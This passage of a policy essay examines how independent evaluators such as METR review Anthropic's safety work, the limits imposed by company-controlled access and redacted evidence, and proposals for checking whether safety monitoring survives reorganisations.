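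The reviewers couldn't check whether Anthropic's internal report on its safety work was accurate, because they hadn't watched the monitoring or interviewed the people who ran it. If a reorganisation had left half the monitoring staff without time to read alerts, the reviewers might have found out only if Anthropic had written it down.

By then Anthropic had announced better access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said on 15 October that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team had six people and Anthropic couldn't veto their conclusions.

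The first results under these terms appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could only guess at such judgements when Anthropic replaced an earlier threshold in February.

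METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence, and METR says much of it could support more than one interpretation.

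More access therefore gave the evaluators more evidence to judge, though the public could check less of it. Anthropic may have good reasons for withholding some of it, since details of how it speeds up its research would be valuable to a rival. That argument is much weaker for a record of a reorganisation, because a list of safety tests and the number of people running them would rarely help anyone build a better model.

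### Reviewers who need permission

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But the law requires banks to admit supervisors, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check because it depends on this invitation, has too few people, and has staff who are too close to those they assess. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a workplace with some of them.

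Anthropic's terms, published a month after Gyges wrote, meet part of the objection. They say evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. METR's criticisms also make it hard to believe that it approves whatever it sees. But a reviewer who expects to need the company's permission again next year has a reason to word criticism mildly, as an embedded tester with a boss might. Outsiders would find this softening hard to detect because they never see any harsher draft.

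A company can also limit a review without editing what reviewers write, by choosing the questions, the dates and the staff whom reviewers may meet. It would help if companies agreed to a fixed period of access that they couldn't end early, and if reviewers announced any cut to their access within a few days. Staff also need some protection, because reviewers won't learn much from employees who are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of METR's main technical contact in October could create that fear, whatever the reason for the dismissal turns out to be.

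Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verifying AI companies' safety, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm. This is a serious objection to the hope that METR can certify that a model is safe.

A reviewer of a reorganisation needs records and interviews, but no new science, to find out whether a test stopped, how many hours people spent on it or who can delay a launch. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could compare the tests each company ran before and after a change, and ask the people who used to run them who runs them now. None of METR's published reviews of the two companies set out to do this.
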